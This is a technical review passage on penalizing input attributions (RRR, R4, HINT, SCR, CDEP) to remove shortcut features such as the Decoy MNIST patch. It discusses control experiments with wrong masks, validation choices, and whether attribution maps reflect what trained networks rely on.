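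The second theorem gives the advantage of this approach. Call an input covered if the trained model has a very small loss on it, and let $C$ be the largest distance, along the shortcut, from any possible input to the nearest covered one. Then

$$\bigl|f(x+[0,\delta]^\top)-f(x)\bigr| \;\le\; 2C\,\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max},$$

where $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest distance along the shortcut from any input to a training point and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. Effective training on perturbed decoys reduces $C$, so the deviation can shrink without a smaller $\alpha/\beta$. This is a conditional promise, because it depends on how well the training covers the possible decoys.

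The perturbations also have to be large enough. With $\kappa = 0.1$, changing the decoy from 0 to 0.1 moves $s(d)$ by only 0.028, so training on such small changes would hardly affect the step. In the experiments, PGD-Ex's accuracy on the half-image decoy likewise rose with the perturbation limit, from 19.1% at a limit of 0.1 to 62.5% at 1 and 74.6% at 2.

The next table gives the main results on that dataset, where each group contains all test images of one digit. The limit for PGD-Ex, chosen on validation data, was 3.

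| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 15.1% | 10.5% |
| Avg-Ex | 29.5% | 19.5% |
| PGD-Ex | 67.6% | 51.4% |
| IBP-Ex | 68.1% | 47.6% |
| RRR | 72.5% | 46.2% |
| PGD-Ex and RRR | 96.9% | 95.8% |
| IBP-Ex and RRR | 96.9% | 95.0% |

RRR has the highest average of the single methods, but combining it with either PGD-Ex or IBP-Ex removes most of the remaining errors. The gradient penalty therefore adds something to training that perturbation alone did not. The 24-point gain over RRR alone also shows that this network could learn the digits well, so the architecture did not cause RRR's low score.

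### Why perturbation weakens when many features are irrelevant

Heo and colleagues explain the weakness of perturbation training with a linear example. Suppose $D$ irrelevant features all equal the target $y$ exactly, while the one relevant feature equals $y$ plus noise of variance $1/K$. If Avg-Ex adds noise of variance 1 to each irrelevant feature, the fitted weights are

$$w_d = \frac{1}{D+K}\ \text{ for each irrelevant feature}, \qquad w_{D+1} = \frac{K}{D+K}\ \text{ for the relevant one}.$$

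The irrelevant features together get a weight of $D/(D+K)$. With $K = 10$, that is 9% for one irrelevant feature, 62% for sixteen (the size of the original square) and 97.5% for 392 (half of a 28 by 28 image). The noise differs from pixel to pixel, so it largely cancels when the model averages over many pixels, and the average still predicts the label very well.

However, this example doesn't explain why adding RRR helps. In a linear model with squared error, independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on the irrelevant features adds $\sigma^2\sum_d w_d^2$ to the expected loss, summed over those features. The gradient of a linear model is its list of weights, so the added term is the squared-gradient penalty with strength $\sigma^2$. At equal strength, RRR would leave the same weight on the irrelevant features.

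The gradients of the trained networks are a better clue. For each training image, Heo and colleagues measured the size of the gradient on the decoy half and its ratio to the gradient on the digit half, then took the median of each measure over all the images.

| Training | Gradient on the decoy | Ratio of decoy to digit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 0.0023 | 0.26 | 72.5% |
| IBP-Ex | 6.7 | 0.05 | 68.1% |

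RRR reduced the gradient on the decoy to almost zero but also reduced the gradient on the digit, which Heo and colleagues attribute to over-smoothing. IBP-Ex left a gradient on the decoy nearly 3,000 times as large as RRR's, but its gradient on the digit was even larger. Combining the two methods made both measures small.

The two networks were about equally accurate, so the size of the penalized attribution was a poor guide to how accurate either network was when the decoy was misleading. A decoy gradient of 0.0023 does not by itself show successful removal, because the digit gradient was of similar size, and the decoy can still change the prediction of a network that responds weakly to everything.

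### Penalizing the largest gradient nearby

Ghitu and colleagues keep the gradient in the loss but look for it in more places. Their method, R4 ("robustly right for the right reasons"), penalizes the largest masked gradient in a neighborhood of each training image:

$$\sum_n\left[\ell\bigl(f(x_n),y_n\bigr) + \lambda\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert\le\varepsilon}\bigl\lVert A_n\odot\nabla_x f(x_n + A_n\odot\xi)\bigr\rVert_2\right].$$

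Only the masked pixels vary within the neighborhood. For $s(d)$ at $d=0$, the RRR penalty is zero, but the largest slope is 0.54 within a distance of 0.1 and 1.5 within 0.5. Even a small neighborhood is enough to detect a step that RRR misses completely.

They motivate the loss with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near an image $x'$ from its derivatives there. If $\Delta$ is a change to the masked pixels and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, then

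$$f(x'+\Delta) \approx f(x') + \nabla f(x')^\top\Delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\Delta^\top H\Delta.$$

RRR reduces the middle term but not the last. The last term grows quadratically with the size of the change, so it matters most for large changes such as repainting a square. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that if the masked gradient stays below $\delta^*$ throughout the neighborhood, the output changes by at most $\delta^*\varepsilon(1+\varepsilon/2)$.

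Their proof assumes that a bound on the gradient also bounds the second derivatives, which is false in general. The slope of $\delta^*\sin(\omega d)/\omega$ never exceeds $\delta^*$, but its second derivative can be as large as $\delta^*\omega$. The conclusion still holds for a simpler reason. Integrating the gradient along the straight line from one image to the other gives a change of at most $\delta^*\varepsilon$. If the neighborhood includes every shade the square could take, repainting the square cannot change the output by more than that.

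If the gradient's maximum over the neighborhood is small, the model is guaranteed to rely little on the decoy throughout that neighborhood, whereas a small gradient at a single point gives no guarantee beyond that point. When R4 removes a decoy, the result is therefore evidence about the neighborhood score, not about the ordinary input gradient.

Finding the exact maximum is again too hard, so R4 has three versions. The random version samples points in the neighborhood and keeps the largest value. The adversarial version uses gradient steps to search for larger values. Both can miss the true maximum, so a small value from either doesn't guarantee that the maximum is small. The certified version gives an upper limit on the maximum by propagating intervals through both the forward pass and the backward pass that computes the gradient, which takes no more than about four times the computation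 of ordinary passes.

The formulas for these versions measure how much the gradient changes from its value at the training image. A penalty on that change alone would miss a linear dependence on the decoy, because a linear function has a constant gradient. The loss as stated penalizes the size of the gradient, so it does not miss this dependence.

### Smoothing as part of RRR's success

Ghitu and colleagues compared R4 with RRR on their version of Decoy MNIST and also measured gradient fragility, the average gap between certified upper and lower bounds on the gradient as the pixels vary within a set range. A low value means the gradient is nearly constant over that range, so the network is close to linear there.

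| Training | Average accuracy | Worst group | Fragility, decoy pixels | Fragility, other pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 63.9% | 22.4% | 497 | 332 |
| RRR | 92.2% | 85.4% | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| IBP-Ex and RRR | 93.1% | 88.1% | 3.4 | 6.4 |
| R4, random | 93.3% | 88.9% | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| R4, adversarial | 93.5% | 89.5% | 2.0 | 6.3 |
| R4, certified | 97.0% | 94.7% | 0.9 | 39.4 |

RRR lowered fragility more than 100-fold on the decoy pixels and about 43-fold on the others, even though its mask covers only the decoy. The network became smoother almost everywhere. The certified version, which used no weight decay on this dataset, was more accurate than RRR and about five times as fragile on the other pixels. The fragility measure somewhat favors the certified version because it uses the same kind of interval bounds as that version's training, but this does not affect the comparison between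 RRR and no penalty.

RRR smoothed the network much more on the skin-lesion images, where fragility fell from 0.42 to 0.0017 on the masked patches and from 0.45 to 0.002 elsewhere. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that the network had become insensitive to both relevant and irrelevant features and learned poorly from both. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 51.7% to 63.0%, but average accuracy fell from 82.0% to 72.5%. The random version of R4 reached 78.2% on the worst group and 87.3% on average. RRR also had the lowest ratio of masked to unmasked fragility of any method on these images, so it would rank first by that ratio alone.

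Smoothing alone does not reliably remove a decoy. The unpenalized network in the original Decoy MNIST experiment had the same weight decay as the penalized one and still scored 55%. In *Spreading a Shortcut Can Reverse AdamW's Advantage over L2*, Treny Ortega (2026) trained small networks without a mask to tell the digit 0 from 1 and 2. Extra inputs carried a shortcut that agreed with the label in 95% of training images. Under ordinary gradient descent, stronger weight decay made the networks rely more on the shortcut. This matches the earlier two-feature example, in which weight decay favored the model that used the decoy.

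The effect also depends on the training algorithm. At the same training loss, networks trained by ordinary gradient descent with weight decay classified 46.9% of the test images correctly when the shortcut pointed to the wrong class, whether the shortcut covered 4 inputs or 196. With AdamW, which applies weight decay differently, accuracy was 76.8% for the 4-input shortcut and 24.0% for the 196-input one, although both had the same overall strength.

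The most plausible explanation of RRR's success is therefore that the penalty flattens the function at the training images and smoothing extends that flatness to other values of the decoy. This makes RRR's success weaker evidence that input gradients are valid explanations, because the penalized network is far smoother than the ordinary one. Input gradients may describe the smooth network fairly well but give a poor description of the ordinary network, which is where somebody needed to find the shortcut.

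### Reliance behind a recovered average

With RRR, accuracy averaged 92.2% but was only 85.4% on the worst group, so the network may still have relied on the decoy for some images. Suppose the whole gap between RRR and the certified version came from images on which the network used only the patch, and that a random patch gives the right answer one time in ten. Then the patch still decided the answer for about 5% of all test images and about 11% of the worst group. These estimates are rough because some of the gap may come from poorer learning of the digits, and accuracy on the worst group varied by about six points between runs. On the half-image decoy, RRR averaged 72.5% but got one digit right less than half the time.

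Repainting the decoy measures this remaining reliance more directly. Heo and colleagues replaced the colored patches in benign skin images with the patch's average color, which makes the area look like skin. Accuracy on these images fell from 99.6% to 82.5% for the network trained with IBP-Ex and RRR, and from 99.0% to 62.2% for the one trained with PGD-Ex alone. The results varied considerably between runs, and the retouched images may be slightly unnatural, but drops of this size suggest that the networks still relied on the patch to classify many of the images.

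An ordinary network trained on photographs of plant leaves had learned to judge whether a leaf was diseased partly from the background. Heo and colleagues masked the background and trained a network with RRR. In its heat maps for three training images, the highlighted pixels were all on the leaf, as intended, though in a small region of it. They then added noise to the background of the test images. The RRR network's accuracy on the worst group was 66.1% at the lowest noise level, 53.4% at ten times that level and 34.8% at thirty times. The network trained with PGD-Ex and RRR fell from 67.2% to 50.8%. A heat map computed at or near a training image does not show how the network will respond to a much larger change in the background.

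Dembinsky and colleagues found a similar imbalance with pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds. Penalties on input gradients increased the share of attribution on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, while accuracy on images with randomized shortcuts rose by at most 1.6 points. In one setting with a colored patch, they combined these penalties with training on altered images. Accuracy improved, the network relied less on the patch and the attribution maps moved towards the clothing, but the maps became worse at predicting which pixels affected the output. They interpret this to mean that training moved the explanation towards the clothing more than it moved the model's behavior.

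## Decoys removed without attributions, and gains from wrong masks

A recovered test score is evidence for an attribution method only if penalizing the attribution caused the recovery. But the penalty also uses a mask, makes the network smoother, and gives the experimenter extra settings to tune, and any of these could help remove a decoy. Control experiments can separate these causes, and the published ones have different results for different penalties.

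### Controls for a causal claim

One control keeps the mask but drops the attribution. The experimenter can use the mask to scramble the irrelevant pixels, or to alter them as in the perturbation training of Heo and colleagues. If this works as well as the penalty, knowing where the decoy was may have been enough. The attribution could still be what removed the decoy in the penalized network, since different methods can have the same effect. But the result weakens the claim that only an attribution that tracks reliance could have removed the decoy.

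Another control keeps the attribution penalty but uses a wrong mask. If accuracy still recovers, the gain did not come from penalizing attribution on the decoy, because the loss did not include that term. This result weakens the argument more than a success without attributions does. An experimenter can also replace both the mask and the attribution with a general regularizer, such as weight decay, to measure how much of the gain any regularization would produce.

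The control should match the treatment in everything except the factor being tested. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) does this for a method that doesn't use attributions. Its network had learned to rely on a patch in a collection of small photographs, and adding the patch to images changed 33.5% of the network's predictions. Further training on images that contradicted the patch reduced this to about 10%. The comparison networks received no further training, training on random images, or training on matched images that lacked the patch. The matched images separate the effect of contradicting the patch from the effect of training for longer.

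### One or two crosses

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) compared attribution penalties with methods that use the same masks without an attribution. In the paper's artificial task, each image contains one or two crosses, at any position, and the number of crosses determines the class. The decoy is a small box in a bottom corner. In the training images, the box is on the left when there is one cross and on the right when there are two. In the validation and test images, the sides are swapped, so a network that relies only on the box has an AUC of 0.

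They used 500 training images, 128 validation images and 128 test images. The network was a ResNet-18, a convolutional network with 18 layers, and they trained it from ten random starting points with each method. The masks outline the crosses, so everything outside them counts as irrelevant. The five methods were:

- RRR, applied to the pixels outside the crosses.
- GradMask, which penalizes the gradient of the difference between the two class scores and so has no blind spot at $p = 0.5$.
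- ActDiff, which runs each image through the network intact and again with the irrelevant pixels shuffled, and penalizes the difference between the two sets of activations in a late layer.
- Adversarial training, in which a second network tries to detect from those activations whether the pixels were shuffled, while the first network learns to prevent this.
- Masked training, which uses only the shuffled images and the ordinary cross-entropy.

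If $\tilde{x}_n$ is the shuffled version of image $x_n$ and $o(x)$ is the list of activations, the ActDiff loss is

$$\sum_n\Bigl[\ell\bigl(f(x_n),y_n\bigr) + \lambda\,\bigl\lVert o(\tilde{x}_n) - o(x_n)\bigr\rVert_2\Bigr].$$

Shuffling scatters the pixels of the box without changing the overall distribution of brightness, and the shuffle is new each time an image is presented. ActDiff, adversarial training and masked training all use the mask, but none computes an attribution.

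The unpenalized network quickly learned to use the box and scored an AUC of 0. Networks trained with masking or ActDiff learned to count the crosses, and adversarially trained networks did too, but with more difficulty. RRR and GradMask stopped the network from depending on the box, but their training was unstable and never reached the best performance. The search for settings chose the lowest learning rate it allowed for RRR and the highest for GradMask, so a wider search might have improved both.

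Removing the decoy in this task required only the mask, not an attribution. The simplest way of using the mask worked better than either gradient penalty.

Viviano and colleagues averaged integrated-gradients maps over 500 test images. The maps moved away from the box for networks trained with RRR, GradMask, ActDiff or adversarial training. The network from masked training also generalized, but its maps still highlighted the box.

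Those maps may have been right. The network never saw an intact box during training, so it could not have learned that the box's side indicates the class. It could still respond to the box, because filters that detect the edges of a cross may also detect the edges of a box. Suppose the network scores an image with one cross 1 and an image with two crosses 2, and a box on either side adds 0.5. The scores become 1.5 and 2.5, which rank the images in the same order, so the AUC stays at 1 despite the box's effect. An attribution of 0.5 to the box would be correct, since deleting the box would lower the score by 0.5.

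### Two X-ray tasks

Viviano and colleagues then built two tasks from real chest X-rays. In the first, the network had to detect an enlarged heart in images from two hospital collections. In training, 90% of the patients with the condition came from one collection and 90% of those without it came from the other, and the test set reversed this. Networks trained on such mixtures often give weight to the patient's shoulders, so the mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. In the second task, the network had to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-rays had passed through the patient from front to back or from back to front. The masks for this task were boxes that experts drew around the affected areas.

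To score each map, they kept as many of its top-ranked pixels as the mask contained. They then divided the number of pixels in both the kept set and the mask by the number in either. The table gives this overlap for integrated gradients, along with the test AUC.

| Training | Heart: AUC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
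| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.08 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.02 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.08 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.05 |

Without the shortcuts, unpenalized networks had AUCs of 0.93 on the heart task and 0.76 on the pneumonia task, so both shortcuts lowered performance substantially. On the heart task, masked training had the highest AUC, although its average map gave even more weight to the shoulders than the unpenalized network's. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised the AUC by 0.48, while the overlap between its maps and the experts' boxes fell.

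Viviano and colleagues plotted AUC against overlap for every trained network. AUC rose with overlap for the crosses but not for the X-rays. They report no correlation coefficients, but those computed from the averages in the table are about 0.5 for the heart task and −0.1 for the pneumonia task. With only six methods, neither is distinguishable from zero.

Viviano and colleagues concluded that attribution maps are an unreliable way to diagnose poor generalization. That follows if "good attribution" means agreement with an expert's mask, which is what they measured, but their results don't show that the maps misdescribed the networks. Two hospitals' images may differ in contrast across the whole chest, including the area inside the mask. A network that relied on this difference would generalize badly, and a correct map would still highlight the area inside the mask. Viviano and colleagues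 acknowledge that their methods cannot remove a confounder there.

The settings also limit what the X-ray results can show. For RRR, the search chose a penalty strength of 0.0001 on both tasks, the smallest value it allowed. On the pneumonia task, RRR also had the same learning rate as the unpenalized network and almost the same AUC and overlap, so the penalty was probably close to inactive, and the result tells us little about input gradients.

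The largest success has a similar problem. In a wider search, ActDiff reached an AUC of 0.71 on the pneumonia task with a penalty strength of about one trillionth. A term multiplied by a trillionth should hardly affect training, though Viviano and colleagues suspect that the penalty is powerful even at very small values. The learning rate is a more plausible cause, since it was 0.000017 for this network and about 0.01 for the unpenalized one. Training an unpenalized network at the lower rate would have tested this.

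The methods that don't use attributions also lowered the AUC on pneumonia images without the shortcut. Masked training lowered it from 0.76 to 0.50, ActDiff to 0.60 and adversarial training to 0.65, while RRR and GradMask lowered it only to 0.75.

### Irrelevant cues in visual question answering

The best-known test with wrong masks comes from visual question answering, in which a model answers a written question about an image. Such models often guess from the question alone. If most training questions about sports have the answer "tennis", a model can do well by answering "tennis" without using the image. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes such guessing by making the frequency of each answer differ between the training and test questions.

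Two methods were meant to correct the habit by making the models more sensitive to the relevant parts of the image. HINT, a loss that Selvaraju and colleagues introduced in 2019, compares the ranking of image regions by input gradient with a human ranking. SCR (self-critical reasoning) penalizes the model when an unimportant region influences the correct answer more than an important one. Both raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points, and their inventors credited the gains to better use of the image.

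In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with wrong cues. For irrelevant cues, they subtracted each human importance score from 1, so the least important regions scored highest. They also tried random scores, either fixed throughout training or redrawn on every pass through the data. The model without cues answered 84.0% of the training questions and 40.1% of the test questions correctly.

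| Cues | HINT, training | HINT, test | SCR, training | SCR, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 73.9% | 48.2% | 75.9% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 71.2% | 48.0% | 75.7% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 72.0% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9% | 48.1% | 69.6% | 49.2% |

The cues made no measurable difference to test accuracy. A HINT model trained with human cues and one trained with wrong cues were also both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions.

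Training accuracy fell by 8 to 14 points in every case, which suggested another explanation to Shrestha and colleagues. They argued that the extra loss disrupts what the model has learned about common answers, which helps when the test set has different common answers. To check this, they replaced the cues with a term that pushes the score of every answer towards zero, whether or not the answer is correct:

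$$L = \text{BCE}(P, a) + \lambda\,\text{BCE}(P, 0).$$

Here $P$ is the list of answer scores, $a$ is the correct list, and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, which treats each answer as a separate yes-or-no prediction. This regularizer uses neither cues nor attributions. It reached 48.9% when applied to a fixed 1% of the training data and 48.2% when applied to all of it. On a version of the dataset where the common answers stay the same, HINT with human cues lowered accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%, as the explanation predicts.

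Human cues moved the attributions slightly in the intended direction. For 29.8% of HINT's correct answers and 19.8% of SCR's, the most influential region was among the three most relevant ones, and these shares were higher than with wrong cues. But accuracy would have risen just as much without this shift.

### Replies on visual grounding

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, accepted the criticism and looked for a method that would pass the test. Their loss combines several terms, only some of which use attributions. They chose their settings on data with the same answer frequencies as the training set, not on a test set with different frequencies. The table shows their results on computer-generated scenes, where the relevant objects are known exactly.

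| Training | Uses a mask | Uses attributions | Accuracy after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | No | 36.8% |
| Hide random objects | No | No | 39.1% |
| Hide irrelevant objects | Yes | No | 40.9% |
| Penalize attributions on irrelevant objects | Yes | Yes | 38.9% |
| Match attributions to the mask | Yes | Yes | 41.6% |
| All terms together | Yes | Yes | 43.8% |
| All terms together, random masks | Wrong mask | Yes | 33.3% |

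With random masks, the gain disappeared and accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, so the information in the masks mattered, unlike in the experiments on HINT and SCR. But the table suggests that the attributions contributed only modestly to the gain. The penalty most like RRR did no better than hiding random objects, which needs no mask. Matching attributions to the mask gained less than a point over hiding the irrelevant objects, and the uncertainty on these figures is about a point.

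Ying and colleagues also examined four million individual predictions. When an attribution was faithful by their measures, agreement with the human mask strongly predicted a correct answer. The probability of a correct answer was about 90% at the highest agreement and about 12.5% at the lowest. When an attribution was unfaithful, agreement barely predicted whether the answer was correct. They point out that this is a correlation, but unfaithful attributions may be one reason why overlap with a mask can fail to track accuracy. Plain input gradients worked best in their loss, ahead of expected gradients and methods that remove objects and record the change.

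Reich and Schultz (2024), in *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA*, traced part of the confusion to the tests. They measured whether each answer relied on the relevant part of the image. On VQA-CPv2, a standard model correctly answered about 36% of the questions without relying on that part and 14% while relying on it. Accuracy on such a test can rise or fall without any change in how the model uses the image.

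They built a stricter test by keeping each question and editing the model's representation of the image so that the correct answer changed, for example from "cat" to "dog" or "bird". The same type of model scored 40.1% with the original images and 16.3% with the edited ones. When they trained it with more accurate descriptions of the relevant objects, it scored 64.4% with the edited images, and most of its correct answers now depended on the right object. This test is much closer to repainting a decoy than VQA-CPv2 is, because a model cannot easily pass it by giving the usual answer to each question.

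### Wrong masks on Decoy MNIST

The warning from visual question answering applies only partly to Decoy MNIST. In VQA-CPv2, the shortcut is in the question, but HINT and SCR act on image attributions. Neither right nor wrong cues mark the shortcut, so it is less surprising that they have the same effect. In Decoy MNIST, the mask covers the shortcut, and test accuracy can recover only if the network responds less, or less harmfully, to those pixels.

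RRR removed the decoy without lowering training accuracy. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* reports that a convolutional network scored 99.9% on the training images of Decoy MNIST both with RRR and without a penalty, while RRR raised its test accuracy from 78.9% to 98.8%.

The same work includes the wrong-mask control. Its "arbitrary" mask is a 5-by-3-pixel rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, where there is no digit or decoy. The work also tests an empty mask and one that covers half of the square. The table shows the change in test accuracy, in percentage points, with the standard deviation over five runs.

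| Penalized attribution | Arbitrary mask | Empty mask | Half of the square | Correct mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradients (RRR) | +3.3 ± 6.4 | +1.0 ± 2.8 | +19.6 ± 1.4 | +19.9 ± 1.2 |
| Grad-CAM | −4.2 ± 6.1 | +1.8 ± 3.0 | +9.5 ± 7.0 | +18.5 ± 1.8 |
| Influence functions | −22.1 ± 39.6 | +1.5 ± 1.9 | +17.2 ± 1.8 | +20.2 ± 1.2 |
| Contextual decomposition (CDEP) | +17.8 ± 1.7 | +3.5 ± 4.5 | +17.9 ± 1.4 | +18.2 ± 1.8 |

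RRR passes because it gained almost 20 points with the correct mask and an amount indistinguishable from zero with a wrong one, so its success depended on where the penalty was applied. CDEP fails because a mask that missed the decoy produced 98% of the gain from the correct mask. The pattern was similar on a version with pictures of clothing, where CDEP gained 12.2 points with the arbitrary mask and 18.4 with the correct one, while RRR gained 1.4 and 31.1.

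CDEP's success on Decoy MNIST is therefore very weak evidence about contextual decomposition, at least for this network. The small effect of the empty mask suggests that the penalty caused the gain, but not by directly lowering the decoy's score. A convolutional network shares its filters across the image, so a strong penalty on one flat, dark area may weaken filters that respond to any flat area, including a gray square. The experiment did not test this explanation.

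RRR's result is only limited evidence against an effect from general smoothing. The arbitrary mask covers pixels that are nearly always black, where the network may have had small gradients to begin with. If so, the penalty and any general smoothing from it would have been weak. A stricter control would increase $\lambda_1$ until the penalty on the wrong pixels was as large as the usual penalty on the square. Masking an empty corner instead would not work well, because the decoy appears in that corner in other images, so the mask would be partly right.

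This control tests whether a penalty worked through the marked pixels, which is part of training-signal validity, but passing it doesn't establish explanatory validity. On a perceptron, the penalty on pixel weights would probably pass too, because with the wrong masks it would leave the corner weights in place, and with them the decoy's influence.

On the version of Decoy MNIST with a half-image decoy, Heo and colleagues included group DRO, a method that uses neither masks nor attributions. It gives extra weight during training to whichever group of images the network handles worst. The groups here are the ten digits, which contain no information about the decoy beyond the ordinary labels. Group DRO raised average accuracy from 15.1% to 64.1%, compared with 72.5% for RRR, although its accuracy on the worst digit was only 28.1%, compared with 46.2% for RRR. Group DRO thus achieved about 85%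 of RRR's gain in average accuracy without any information about the decoy's location.

### Choosing settings on data with a broken decoy

The way Heo and colleagues chose their settings helps explain Group DRO's result. They kept the settings that did best on validation images in which, as in the test images, the decoy always corresponds to a wrong digit. This selection favored networks that ignored the decoy, whatever the training method, and gave each method information that its training loss did not contain.

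Viviano and colleagues did the same, and also ran an experiment in which the validation set had the same shortcut as the training set. They could not tune the penalty strength in that experiment, so they set it to 1 for every method with a penalty and kept the other settings from the original search. The table compares the resulting test AUCs with the original ones.

| Training | Heart, shortcut reversed in validation | Heart, shortcut intact | Pneumonia, shortcut reversed in validation | Pneumonia, shortcut intact |
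|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| RRR | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

The gains on the heart task mostly remained. On the pneumonia task, ActDiff fell from 0.68 to 0.33, below the unpenalized network. Its learning rate was the same and its penalty strength was similar (1 instead of 1.6). An important remaining difference is that the validation set also determined which stage of training to keep. Much of ActDiff's original success may have come from stopping before the network relied heavily on the shortcut.

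Ordinary validation would also have picked the wrong method. On both tasks, masked training had the lowest AUC on the validation images with the shortcut intact and the highest on the test images. Viviano and colleagues therefore recommend validating on data from a different source, such as another hospital, even if nobody knows exactly how it differs. This is sensible advice for building a good classifier, but following it makes the final accuracy weaker evidence about an attribution.

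A rough calculation shows why. Suppose a penalty on a valid attribution removes the decoy at 30% of settings and a penalty on an invalid one does so at 10%. If the experimenter tries one setting and it works, the result favors validity by 3 to 1, which raises a 50% chance of validity to 75%. With 20 independent settings, the chance that at least one works is 99.9% for the valid attribution and 88% for the invalid one. The ratio falls to 1.14, and a success raises the 50% chance only to 53%. Real settings resemble one another, so 20 trials count for fewer than 20 independent ones, but trying more settings still weakens the evidence.

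Other experiments on Decoy MNIST vary in this respect. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* tried penalty strengths from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and kept the one with the highest test accuracy for each method, which was 10 for RRR and 1,000,000 for CDEP. Rieger and colleagues say only that they chose $\lambda$ for Decoy MNIST by cross-validation on the validation set, and don't say whether the gray patches there still matched the digits. The high accuracy they report doesn't settle the question. If the patches still matched, every reasonable value of $\lambda$ might have scored near 99% in validation, and the choice among them could have been nearly arbitrary.

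Ross and colleagues recommend balancing the sizes of the two loss terms, which avoids the problem if the experimenter fixes this rule in advance. Searching for the best penalty strength is also acceptable if the same search is run for the controls. In the wrong-mask experiment, RRR was run with an arbitrary mask only at the penalty strength that had worked best among the several tried with the correct mask. A fairer comparison would repeat the whole search with the wrong mask and report the highest accuracy found.

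## When penalized and unpenalized attributions disagree

A wrong-mask control can show that a penalty worked by acting on the decoy, but not whether the penalized attribution describes the trained network correctly. Training pushed the attribution's score on the decoy towards zero, so a low score mainly confirms that the optimization succeeded. For example, the network with the flat-ended step had a decoy gradient of exactly zero at every training image, yet it based every prediction on the decoy.

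A low attribution score on the decoy is stronger evidence that the network ignores it if the attribution was not in the loss, because training did not directly favor low values. LIME should also stop marking the gray square if RRR has removed the network's reliance on it. But if RRR has only flattened the gradients at the training images, LIME may still detect the reliance, because it alters whole parts of an image at once.

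This check is weaker when the two methods are closely related. A penalty on input gradients, for example, tends to lower integrated gradients too.

### The wrong reason score

Friedrich and colleagues trained a network on Decoy MNIST without a penalty and with six different corrections, five times each, and then compared four kinds of attribution map for the trained networks. The network had two convolutional layers, with 20 and 50 filters of 5 by 5 pixels, followed by two fully connected layers. Each training run lasted 50 epochs.

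To compare the maps they used the wrong reason score from *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*:

$$\text{WR}(X,M) = \frac{\text{sum}\bigl(b_\alpha(\text{norm}^+(\text{expl}(X)))\circ M\bigr)}{\text{sum}(M)}.$$

Here $\text{expl}(X)$ is the attribution map for image $X$, and $M$ is the mask. The function $\text{norm}^+$ sets negative values to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. Then $b_\alpha$ turns every value above a threshold $\alpha$ into 1 and every other value into 0. The threshold is the mean pixel value over all the maps for the test set. Multiplying by the mask, pixel by pixel, keeps only the values on the decoy.

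The score is the share of the decoy's area that the map highlights. If 4 of the decoy's 16 pixels exceed the threshold, the score is 25%. The published figures are averages over the test images.

### Seven networks on Decoy MNIST

This version of HINT, one of the six corrections, rewards the network when its Grad-CAM map matches the digit, but does not directly penalize the square. Counterexamples are copies of the training images with the square randomized and the label unchanged. They add no term to the loss, so training with them uses no attributions.

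| Training | Test accuracy | WR, input gradients | WR, Grad-CAM | WR, integrated gradients | WR, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 78.9% | 23.1% | 38.7% | 41.3% | 59.8% |
| Input gradients (RRR) | 98.8% | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.0% | 32.1% |
| Grad-CAM | 97.4% | 11.9% | 1.5% | 21.0% | 33.3% |
| Influence functions | 99.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% | 17.8% | 37.7% |
| CDEP | 97.1% | 15.0% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 37.9% |
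| HINT | 96.6% | 21.9% | 46.8% | 40.3% | 53.8% |
| Counterexamples | 98.9% | 7.3% | 14.7% | 19.0% | 36.9% |

All six corrections brought accuracy close to the 98.8% of a network trained without squares, but the attribution maps improved much less evenly. RRR reduced the share of the square highlighted by input gradients to 0.0% and also lowered it for integrated gradients, but Grad-CAM still highlighted 13.3% of the square and LIME 32.1%. The Grad-CAM penalty nearly removed the square from the Grad-CAM map, but input gradients still highlighted 11.9% of it.

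Friedrich and colleagues infer that the corrected model "still relies on wrong reasons". They also write that the leftover scores are a reason to doubt the attribution methods themselves. For most of the networks, the accuracy figures support the second conclusion better than the first.

A rough estimate, like the earlier one for RRR and R4, shows why. If the whole shortfall from 98.8% comes from images where the square alone determines the answer, then the square determined about 22% of the unpenalized network's answers, about 2% after the Grad-CAM penalty, and almost none after RRR. The 32.1% that remains for LIME after RRR can therefore hardly mean that the square determines a third of the answers.

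The contrast is sharpest for HINT. By the same estimate, it cut the share of answers decided by the square from 22% to 2.5%. Anyone who judged the network by its maps would conclude that nothing had improved, because the input-gradient score fell only from 23.1% to 21.9% and the Grad-CAM score rose from 38.7% to 46.8%. (The *Typology* gives 11.9% rather than 21.9% for HINT's input gradients, with the same standard deviation, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

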